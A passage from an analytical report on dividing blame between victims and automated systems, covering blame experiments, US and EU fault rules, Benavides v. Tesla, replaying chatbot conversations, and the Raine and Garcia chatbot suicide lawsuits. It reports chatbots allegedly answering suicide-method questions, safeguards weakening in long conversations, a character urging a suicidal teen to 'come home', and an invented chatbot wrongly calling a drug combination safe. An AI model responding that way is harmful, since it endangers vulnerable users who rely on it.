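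The way a question is worded can also affect how people assign blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises experiments by Minjoo Joo, in which participants blamed an AI more if they thought it had a humanlike mind. They then blamed the AI's company less when they had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

### The moral crumple zone

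The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming that person protects the system and the company behind it. The operator in Tempe is an obvious candidate.

An experiment fully supports the idea only if it shows both that people blame the human heavily and that the human could have done little. Awad and colleagues' results support only the first claim, because the human in their stories could have saved the pedestrian by swerving.

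*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022) comes closer. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, 250 people each read one of five stories about a crash involving a partially automated car. TU Delft, the researchers' university, reported that participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash. In the path model's terms, they saw that the driver's capacity was low but didn't reduce the blame to match.

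A defender of these participants could say that the terms of use for such cars require the driver to supervise, so a driver who stops watching has broken that duty before the emergency begins. This argument is fair for a driver who watches a film at the wheel, but much weaker for one whose mind wandered because of automation complacency.

The crumple zone seems to need a human who is officially in charge. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (Pöllänen, Read and colleagues, 2020), 396 people divided blame differently when the car was fully automated, placing little on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. The idea therefore fits partial automation best. When the operator dies, as in the Mountain View crash, any excess blame placed on the operator falls on the victim.

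### What the experiments show about victims

Most of these experiments were not designed to study victims. In Awad and colleagues' stories, the pedestrian is simply in the car's path, and participants rated only the human and the machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham note in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier research mostly covered a single agent or a machine under human supervision. Results about supervisors may not apply to pedestrians, who don't supervise the car.

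Stojilović and colleagues asked participants about the victim, who was driving the other car. The description of the collision was the same whether it involved a self-driving car or a human taxi driver. Participants gave the victim 26 points of blame in the self-driving version and 21 in the taxi version. They were also more confident in the self-driving version that the victim's car had caused the crash (36 points against 30).

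Stojilović and colleagues call the extra blame for the victim disconcerting. They suggest that people look for someone to blame beyond the vehicle, and may also assume that self-driving cars are more capable than human drivers. That assumption is not evidence of what a particular victim did, though it might lead to a reasonable guess about an unexplained crash if self-driving cars do cause fewer crashes. An investigator who relies on it is using the system's general record in place of missing evidence about one person.

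Some studies use a victim who broke a rule. Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) gave 284 people a story in which, according to Zhang and colleagues, a car hit a jaywalking pedestrian. Participants blamed an AI driver more than a human one, so the pedestrian's mistake didn't remove the extra blame for machines. But the study can't show how much difference the jaywalking made, because every participant read about a jaywalker.

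Two master's students, Frederike Lüttich and Jule Rüterbories, tested this directly in a study reported in Bauer (2025), in *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 2)*. They asked 420 people in Germany about a woman crossing a foggy road, either lawfully or against a red light. A self-driving car or a human driver detects her too late to brake. The car then either hits and kills her or swerves into a wall, killing the person inside. Participants answered yes or no to whether the car, or the driver, was morally responsible.

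57% said yes when the woman crossed lawfully, compared with 46% when she crossed on red. Who died had a much larger effect, with 70% saying yes when the pedestrian died and 34% when the driver did. More participants held the human driver responsible (58%) than the self-driving car (44%), the opposite of Franklin and colleagues' result. People may be more willing to blame a machine than to call it morally responsible.

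The study was a class project, and its result for the red light is not strong. The students didn't ask how responsible the woman was, and they don't report whether her crossing on red excused the car more than it excused the human driver. The example they print for the lawful version also has her crossing on red, presumably by mistake.

Even so, the 11-point drop shows how a victim's misconduct can affect a judgement about the system. In the printed example, the car's sensors detect the woman too late, and nothing suggests that the traffic light affected them. Blaming the car less is defensible, since a driver with a green light has less reason to expect someone in the road. But an investigator would be wrong to conclude that the late detection depended on her breaking the law.

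In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, the victim's conduct changed what the driver could foresee, so it was relevant to whether the driver could prevent the crash. A pedestrian who steps backwards into the road gives a driver less warning than one who faces the traffic and looks both ways. When there was less warning, participants generally blamed the vehicle less and the other people involved more. The shift of blame towards the other people was about the same whether a human or a machine was driving.

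Neither study tested a pedestrian who was drunk or looking at a phone. Few experiments seem to test victims' conduct directly, compared with the many on drivers, so it is too early to estimate how much a victim's mistake reduces blame for an automated system.

### Using these results in an investigation

An investigator can guard against some of these effects by choosing words carefully. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, described workplace and other accidents to 145 people and changed only whether the text called the equipment an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one story, the equipment was moving a metal rod that impaled a worker repairing a nearby conveyor belt. Participants blamed the "robot" about 0.3 points more on a seven-point scale, and a second study with 143 people found a similar difference. The label did not change how much people blamed the manager responsible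 for safety. A report on the warehouse collision should therefore describe what the carrier detected and did, and avoid labels that make it sound more or less independent.

The order in which an analyst reads the evidence can also help. Hong and colleagues found that people blamed the driver more when the victim died than when the victim survived, but a detector that misses someone has failed in the same way whether the person breaks a leg or escapes unhurt. An analyst who examines the detector's log before reading about the injury, or about the site rule the worker broke, is less likely to let either influence the description of the failure.

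An investigator can easily check a draft by rewriting it with a human driver in place of the automated system, keeping the evidence the same, and asking a colleague who hasn't seen the original what the victim contributed. If the colleague's answer differs from the original draft's, the draft may rely on assumptions about humans and machines. The difference may be justified if a human and a machine could have foreseen or done different things, but the report should then give evidence of that.

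These experiments don't measure what caused a real accident, because the experimenters decided what happened in each story. Even ratings of "cause" reflect more than a but-for judgement. In Carro and Lagnado's low-agency story, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) or without the AI (22), yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. From ratings of how much the Tempe pedestrian caused her own death, an investigator could learn about public opinion, but not whether the software would have recognised her in a crosswalk.

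## How courts and mock jurors divide fault

In US civil lawsuits, jurors who find several people at fault usually assign each a percentage, and state law determines who pays how much based on those percentages. The rules vary so much between states that, with the same percentages, one victim can recover most of the loss and another nothing.

### One loss under different rules

Suppose the warehouse carrier hits a visiting courier instead of an employee. Injured employees in the United States normally claim workers' compensation and can't sue their employer for carelessness. The courier's losses come to $100,000. Jurors put 20% of the fault on him for stepping over the line, 50% on the manufacturer and 30% on the warehouse company.

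Under *contributory negligence*, which Maryland, Virginia and a few other places still apply, any fault by the victim defeats the claim. *Comparative fault* only reduces the victim's damages by his share of the fault. Many states combine comparative fault with a cut-off. Under the 50% bar, a victim with half the fault or more recovers nothing (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). Some states instead bar recovery only when the victim has more than half the fault.

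| Rule | Courier 20% at fault | Courier 49% at fault | Courier 50% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative fault | $80,000 | $51,000 | $50,000 |
| Comparative fault with a 50% bar | $80,000 | $51,000 | $0 |

Under the 50% bar, one percentage point of fault can cost the courier $51,000. Under contributory negligence, any fault bars him from recovering damages, so whether his step counts as fault matters far more than how serious it was.

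If the courier is 20% at fault and the state uses comparative fault, the two defendants owe him $80,000 between them. Under *several liability*, each owes only its own share: $50,000 from the manufacturer and $30,000 from the warehouse company. If the warehouse company is bankrupt, the courier gets $50,000. Under *joint and several liability*, he can collect the whole $80,000 from the manufacturer, which then has to try to recover $30,000 from the warehouse company. Under this rule, even a defendant with 1% of the fault can end up paying the other defendants' shares.

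Some states compromise by making a defendant pay for the others only if its own share of fault passes a threshold, often half. Others spread a bankrupt party's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. Under the second rule, the courier and the manufacturer would absorb the missing $30,000 in the ratio 20 to 50, and the courier would receive about $71,400.

None of these amounts depends on whether the detector would also have missed the courier behind the line.

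### Keeping the defect apart from the conduct

Some legal doctrines treat the product's defect and the victim's conduct separately. One is *superseding cause*, a later act, usually unforeseeable, that breaks the causal chain. The courier's careless step into the lane wouldn't qualify, but if someone threw him in front of the carrier, a court might treat that as superseding. The detector would still have missed him, so a finding of superseding cause doesn't show that the product worked.

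Courts handle product misuse similarly. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out two tests for a defective design under Florida law. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturer therefore can't defeat a claim just by showing that someone misused the product, although jurors may reduce a careless victim's compensation. The court also notes that manufacturers don't have to insure the public against every foreseeable accident.

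The doctrine of *crashworthiness* comes closest to the distinction an incident analyst needs. US courts developed it after *Larsen v. General Motors*, a 1968 case about a steering column that struck a driver's head in a collision. Because some drivers will inevitably crash, a carmaker has to give people reasonable protection when they do. If it doesn't, it is liable for the added injury, even if the victim caused the collision.

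Suppose a careless driver hits a tree and would have suffered $30,000 of injuries in a well-designed car. In the actual car, the fuel tank catches fire and the injuries total $100,000. The carmaker is liable for the extra $70,000. A court reaches that figure by comparing the actual injuries with those the same crash would have caused in a well-designed car.

Courts disagree about whether the driver's carelessness should reduce the $70,000. Most US courts let jurors reduce the award for it, so a driver with 40% of the fault would receive $42,000. A minority don't, because a carmaker has to plan for crashes whether or not the driver was careless. South Carolina's Supreme Court took the minority position in *Donze v. General Motors* (2017), while Iowa's abandoned it in 2009. Florida's Supreme Court adopted the minority position in 2001, but the legislature overturned it in 2011.

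The minority position fits the idea of failure dependence better, since the tank would have caught fire no matter who was to blame for hitting the tree. The majority can reply that the driver's carelessness was still a but-for cause of the burns, and that a drunk driver shouldn't recover as much as one who swerved to avoid a child. This is a reasonable argument about fairness, but it doesn't show that the driver contributed to the defect.

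The dragging in San Francisco is structured like a crashworthiness case. The pedestrian's crossing led to the first impact, and the robotaxi then caused a separate injury when it moved again. Under the minority view, her crossing would not reduce her compensation for the dragging. The doctrine is harder to apply to emergency braking, which is meant to prevent or soften the first collision. A court would have to compare the injury at the actual impact speed with the injury at the speed to which a properly working system would have slowed the car.

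### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot went through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing near it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Neither victim influenced how the car drove, so the dispute was entirely between the operator and the system's maker. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the case as the first of its kind with a third-party victim. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver bringing the claim had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on Tesla.

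The driver in Key Largo admitted that he had dropped his phone and reached down for it, and he told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking". He also accepted that watching for stop signs was his job. According to the court's order, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. Tesla also had evidence of how this driver used Autopilot. In three months, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. It had already locked him out once on the trip that ended in the crash.

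In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called the driver the sole cause of the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Before the trial, the judge had rejected the claim that he was indisputably the sole cause. She held that an injury can have several legal causes, and that jurors could reasonably find that Autopilot's design had made him complacent.

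As in the San Antonio crash, the evidence for complacency was stronger for drivers in general than for this one. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser and an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be speculative to say the driver would not have been using his phone without Autopilot. Another of the plaintiffs' experts agreed that people run the same stop sign in cars without it. The judge answered that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility. They needed enough evidence for jurors to find it more likely than not that a defect was a substantial factor. That standard makes sense for compensation, but an investigator could meet it and still not know whether this driver would have looked up without Autopilot.

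The evidence also leaves open whether the car's failure depended on the driver. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. If it had, the failure to brake depended on his pressing the pedal, though not on his using his phone. But Tesla also argued that the warning and braking systems were designed to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a parked one. If so, the car would probably have failed to respond even if he hadn't pressed the accelerator. Both arguments helped Tesla's defence, but they support opposite conclusions about whether the failure depended on the driver.

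Tesla's expert tried to show what 2019 technology could do by driving cars at night, at about 60 mph, towards the side of a parked vehicle. The judge admitted these tests but excluded others, run at 25 mph in daylight, because those conditions differed too much from the crash. The plaintiffs objected that the expert had not switched on the test cars' driver assistance, whereas they maintained that Autopilot had been active in the Key Largo crash. The judge left that dispute to the jury.

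In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. The driver had already settled with the plaintiffs, but jurors in Florida can assign a share to someone who is not on trial. The damages, which combine figures from Tesla's motion and Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, work out as follows:

| | Value of the loss | Tesla's 33% |
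|---|---|---|
| Death of Naibel Benavides Leon | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | about $129 million | $42.6 million |

Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct and are not reduced to match its share of fault. In total, Tesla owed $243 million, nearly twice the whole loss, although jurors had put most of the fault on the driver. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and Tesla refused.

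The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding or destroying crash data, some of which a specialist working for them eventually recovered from the car's computer. The judge found no bad faith by Tesla and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, but she let their lawyers present evidence about how the company had handled the data. Tesla argues that this "sideshow" turned the jury against it. If Tesla is right, its share of fault may partly reflect how it behaved after the crash, which can't have caused the crash.

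In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of all three states filed a brief asking the court to reverse the judgment. According to Electrek, they asked the court, if it did not reverse, to at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owed, or about $128 million. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla that month. The appeal was still pending in August.

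Few of these disputes reach a verdict. In September 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash in which a car on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Verdicts are therefore a poor sample of how fault would usually be shared between drivers and carmakers.

### How the Tempe cases ended

No jury divided fault for the death in Tempe either. Uber settled with members of the pedestrian's family within two weeks of the crash and did not disclose the terms. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime.

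In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This outcome looks like a moral crumple zone, since the only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat. But prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed a crime, and criminal courts don't reduce guilt by a percentage for what a victim or a company contributed. The decision not to charge Uber doesn't contradict the NTSB's criticism of its safety culture, and the operator's plea doesn't show that the software would have worked if the pedestrian had used a crosswalk.

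### The European rule

Under Article 13 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage along with the defect. But if a third party's act contributed, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount, although it may be able to recover some of it from the third party.

If a court applied this rule to the Key Largo crash and found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims compensation for the whole loss, not just one-third of it, because the driver was a third party. The courier in the warehouse could still lose part of his compensation because he stepped over the line, but not because the warehouse company had let pallets block the walkway.

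The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The EU's 1985 directive, which still covers older products, has much the same rule on fault. The main change for AI is that the new directive explicitly counts software as a product. It also lets victims hold several companies jointly and severally liable, and Nguyen and colleagues cite this in support of a similar rule for generative AI in the United States.

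### What mock jurors do with an AI's share

A court can't make software pay damages, however much people blame it. Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors divide that blame when they must assign it to people and companies.

In November 2026, they reported an experiment with 199 US adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four invented cases:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A scam uses a voice cloned from the family's online videos, and the victim doesn't check the story before paying.
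- **Weight-loss plan.** A user passes an AI diet plan to a friend with a history of kidney problems, who ignores advice to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor gives an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system, which later reveals it.
- **Data loss.** An AI system deletes business files from a shared server, whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI system. In the second, they divided it again after learning that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault. In the last, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

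In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and data-loss cases, which the researchers had written to include the deploying company in the chain of causes.

To find out where the AI's share went, the researchers compared each second answer with two benchmarks. Three participants happened to start with the same division for the leaked manuscript, which makes the method easy to follow:

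| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| *Absolute benchmark* | 10 | 55 | 35 | |
| *Proportional benchmark* | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | |
| Participant A, second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | |
| Participant B, second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | |
| Participant C, second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | |

The absolute benchmark gives all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer, so any of them that end up with the victim or the user have "leaked". The proportional benchmark divides each remaining party's share by 0.85, so the three total 100 in the same ratios. By this benchmark, blame has leaked only if the victim or the user gets more than their rescaled share. Both benchmarks ignore very small differences.

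Participant A leaked nothing. Participant B leaked by the absolute measure but not by the proportional one, because B raised everyone's share by the same proportion. Participant C leaked by both measures, and lowered the deployer's share from 40 to 30 although there were 15 more points to assign. If the author's loss were $100,000, the author would recover $90,000 under comparative fault using A's figures and $75,000 using C's.

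Among answers that had blamed the AI, blame leaked in 71 of 97 (73%) by the absolute measure and 26 of 95 (27%) by the proportional measure. The victim's share rose beyond the benchmark in 40 answers by the absolute measure and 13 by the proportional measure.

The gap between 73% and 27% comes from a legal choice about whether to treat an AI system like an employee or a bankrupt defendant. If the AI is like an employee, the deployer should take its whole share of fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, for example, the court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, courts usually scale up the other parties' shares. The absolute measure will usually count a juror who does this as leaking blame. The 27% is therefore better evidence that people turned against the victim or the user, while the 73% shows how often a deployer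 would escape part of the AI's share.

Even the lower figure may be too high, because some participants may have changed their minds simply from rereading the case. The researchers couldn't check for this because they had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing that the AI couldn't bear fault. The 97 answers also came from only 74 people, who worked alone from one-paragraph stories.

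The last phase tested whether people adjust their findings to get the victim paid, and few did. Under rules with a sharp cut-off, 3.9% of answers crossed it, compared with 2.3% in the group that learned only about gradual rules. The researchers pooled all four cut-off rules, adjusted for earlier answers, and estimated that the rules made a result favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin from 0.3 to 7.6. None of the four rules had a clear effect on its own.

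Still, one participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the 50% bar, and gave essentially the same reasons as before. Another raised a deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold for making it pay everyone's share, based on an assumption that the case description didn't support. None of the participants who explained their change mentioned the money.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault by AI companies if the law made careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable. The data support this only weakly, because many answers were too far from a cut-off for a small change to matter. The proposal also wouldn't help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers by the absolute measure.

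### From percentages back to causes

If jurors put any share of the fault on a victim, such as 20%, an investigator can fairly safely infer that they thought the harm would probably not have happened without the victim's conduct (the but-for test). Nguyen and colleagues taught their participants, in line with US negligence law, that conduct counts as fault only if it passes this test, it was careless, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. The inference assumes that jurors follow such instructions.

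Conduct can pass the but-for test without being a fault. In one of the training examples, thieves steal a pensioner's identity and his retirement benefits. They couldn't have done so if he had died before retirement, but staying alive isn't a fault. Similarly, Benavides Leon would have lived if she had been standing somewhere else, and the jury assigned her no share of the fault.

The percentages do not measure causal contribution and at best rank how badly people behaved. Participant C raised the victim's fault from 10% to 25% although nothing in the story had changed. Participants also answered yes-or-no versions of the path model's questions about cause, duty and capacity for each party. When a participant gave identical answers for two parties, their shares in the second phase were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. The answers predicted the order of the shares much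 better, with the party that had more of these factors against it receiving at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons.

The problem is worse in product cases. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design without having been careless, so jurors may have to weigh a driver's carelessness against a flaw in a machine, with no common unit for comparing the two.

No one can infer failure dependence from a verdict either. The courier's step over the line was equally careless whether the carrier had detector A or detector B from the earlier comparison, and jurors could reasonably assign him 20% of the fault in both cases. But his position greatly changed detector B's miss rate without affecting detector A's.

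An analyst who coded the Key Largo crash as "33% caused by Autopilot" would therefore record something the jury never measured. The plaintiffs had several theories of what was wrong with the car, including that it monitored the driver poorly and allowed Autopilot to be used on unsuitable roads, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between them. The evidence that the car had detected the Tahoe and given no audible warning is much more useful for working out what went wrong, and would be just as useful if the jury had found for Tesla.

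## When the victim was using the system: chatbots and software agents

A pedestrian affects a robotaxi mainly by being in a particular place. A chatbot user affects the chatbot by writing to it, so the user's words are both victim conduct and system input. The reply nearly always depends on those words. An investigator therefore learns little from the fact that there would have been no bad reply if the user had written nothing, just as they would learn little from the fact that a pallet carrier can't fail to detect a worker who stayed at home.

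It is more useful to ask whether the system would also have failed for a user who had done nothing wrong, or who had worded the same request slightly differently.

The same-inputs check settles this quickly for some kinds of misconduct. Suppose a chatbot's terms of use require a parent's permission for anyone under 18, and a 16-year-old signs up without asking. If nothing in the account or the messages reveals the lack of permission, a 16-year-old with permission could have typed the same messages, and the chatbot would have been just as likely to reply badly. The breach may have affected the outcome, because a parent might have said no, but it didn't contribute to the reply. When the misconduct is part of the messages, such as a lie about who the user is, the investigator needs to run an experiment.

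### Replaying the conversation

In an invented case, a man who takes a blood thinner has been talking to a pharmacy's chatbot for an hour, mostly about sleep and diet. After about 80 messages, he asks whether he can also take a common painkiller. He is tired of being told to see a doctor, so he falsely says he is a nurse. The chatbot replies that the combination is safe, but the painkiller makes bleeding more likely, and a few days later he is in hospital.

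The investigator first defines the failure as "the reply says that the combination is safe", which mentions neither the man nor his injury. The investigator then gives the same model, with the same settings, the recorded conversation up to and including the man's question, and lets it answer again. This is done with and without the lie, in the original conversation and in a new one, and each version is run 2,000 times because the answers vary. Someone who doesn't know which version produced a reply decides whether it counts as a failure.

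| Version | Failures in 2,000 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversation, says he is a nurse | 600 | 30% |
| Long conversation, claim removed | 500 | 25% |
| New conversation, says he is a nurse | 60 | 3% |
| New conversation, claim removed | 40 | 2% |

In the long conversation, the lie raised the failure rate by 5 percentage points, so its probability of necessity is about one in six under the assumptions given earlier. The length of the conversation mattered far more, raising the rate from 2% to 25% without the lie. Talking for an hour to a chatbot that allows it isn't misconduct, and an honest user who did the same would have faced most of the risk.

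Even the extra 5 points came from the chatbot being less careful with people who say they are nurses, not from his dishonesty. A real nurse who typed the same words would have faced the same 30% risk, because the painkiller is no safer for a nurse.

With 2,000 runs of each version, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 3 points either way. With only 200, it would have been about 9 points, and the investigator couldn't have said whether the lie had any effect.

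The investigator should also test several ordinary rewordings of the question that keep the facts the same. If the failure rate ranges from 5% to 60% across these versions, the man's wording helped trigger the failure, but no one could reasonably expect him to have known which wording was safe.

### What a replay can't restore

The version of the system that failed may no longer exist. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave unsuitable responses in mental health emergencies at least a quarter less often than GPT-4o. By October the company had updated the default model again, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a further 65–80% cut in responses that fell short. Replaying an old conversation on a newer model can't show how the old version would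 have responded to different messages. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash with later software had the same limitation.

Memory features can also change the input. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to another and are kept only for a limited time. An investigator who replays the last conversation without its note is giving the system a different input. Writing a new note may not help, because the original may have contained a mistake that the new one lacks. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

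The most awkward problem is that the system's earlier replies influence what the user writes later. If the pharmacy's chatbot had said at message 30 that it could speak more freely to professionals, that remark would have been part of the cause of the man's lie at message 80. Replaying the conversation with only the lie removed would still attribute the lie entirely to him. The same causal arrow, from the system to the victim's conduct, complicated the warehouse model.

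An investigator can find the chatbot's first inadequate reply, replace it with a better one, and restart the conversation from there. A person or a program then has to play the user, because the user's recorded messages no longer fit the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. A simulated user can show how the chatbot tends to behave over many exchanges, but not what this particular person would have written.

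### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive that August. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the complaint, he first used the chatbot for homework and later told it he was thinking of suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, and that it answered his questions about methods. They also say OpenAI could have blocked such exchanges. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they note in the complaint that the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

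OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. In its answer to the lawsuit, described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that, by his own account, people around him had ignored his requests for help. The company also blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, in a passage of the filing quoted by Futurism.

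His history and the people around him bear on outcome dependence, because they help show whether he would have died without ChatGPT. They have very little bearing on whether ChatGPT failed. Many of the replies could have been terrible, as the family claims, even if OpenAI is right that he would have died anyway. His vulnerability can't excuse a bad reply either, because suicide safeguards are meant for people at risk of suicide.

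The misuse argument combines claims that need to be assessed separately. If Adam broke the terms of use in a way the system couldn't detect, the breach would not have changed its replies. Messages he wrote to get around a refusal might have changed them, and a replay without those messages could measure by how much. It is hard to accept that the conversations as a whole were unforeseeable, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refer people to crisis services and, according to the complaint, its systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The company could reply that it foresaw such conversations and that the referrals were its precaution, but the dispute would then be about whether the precaution was good enough. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

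Both sides' counts can mislead. The complaint says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, but ChatGPT's total could include replies urging him to get help. If OpenAI's referrals numbered about 100 and each answered a different flagged message, more than 270 flagged messages got no referral. Some of those may not have needed one, and the flags may cover messages from both Adam and ChatGPT. Still, the numbers fit a safeguard that worked intermittently better than one that always worked or never did.

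OpenAI has described one possible reason for that. On the day the family sued, it wrote that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the conversation give an answer that breaks OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI could describe this failure mode without mentioning any victim, and the long conversation that triggers it is not misuse.

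The weakness seems to have been substantial. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that new updates had improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting rate, but the new rate can't exceed 100%, so the old one was at most two-thirds. ChatGPT therefore fell short in at least a third of those tests before the updates, a year after Adam's death. OpenAI had designed the tests to be difficult, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warned that error rates on similar tests don't represent average use.

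None of this shows that length caused the replies Adam received. To test this, an investigator with access to the old model could resubmit each message that got a bad reply near the start of a new conversation, with just enough context to keep its meaning. If the replies improved, the length of the conversation probably mattered; if they didn't, ChatGPT had a different weakness that could affect users from their first day.

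A replay would need the complete transcripts, because any earlier message might affect a reply. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the family quoted the chats selectively and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

The case has not reached a verdict. A California court combined it with similar lawsuits in a single proceeding, which now covers claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman was still settling who would lead the plaintiffs' side.

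### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google that October. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, says that characters sent him romantic messages, and that when he wrote about suicide, the app offered no meaningful safeguard and steered the conversation back to the subject. Just before he died, a character told him to "come home" to her.

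That last message shows why an investigator can't judge replies one at a time. Read alone, "come home" seems harmless, and a person checking replays for failures might pass it. Its meaning depends on the earlier conversation, and a replay without his earlier messages would lose that context. The alleged failure to respond to his suicidal thoughts is easier to test. Any user who needed the safeguard would have had to write something similar, so the investigator can't substitute a more careful message for his.

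The input may also have included another person's words. Users had created most of the app's characters, so an investigator would need the character's description as well as the chat. If the boy's messages produced safe replies when paired with a different description, the failure would have depended on whoever wrote the character and on the company that let it talk to a 14-year-old.

Carro and Lagnado mention both boys' deaths and list parental oversight and the authorities' role in protecting minors among the other possible causes. Like OpenAI's points about Adam's circumstances, these factors concern how someone might have prevented the death, and would not change what the chatbot said.

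No jury has decided what caused the death of Garcia's son. Garcia's lawyers wanted the companies to be strictly liable for harm to minors from "foreseeable use" of the product, wording that anticipates a defence of misuse. Character.AI argued that the Constitution protected its chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)).

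It may now be harder to find out. Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. A buyer would have little commercial reason to keep a model from 2024 running.

### Medical advice that got lost on the way

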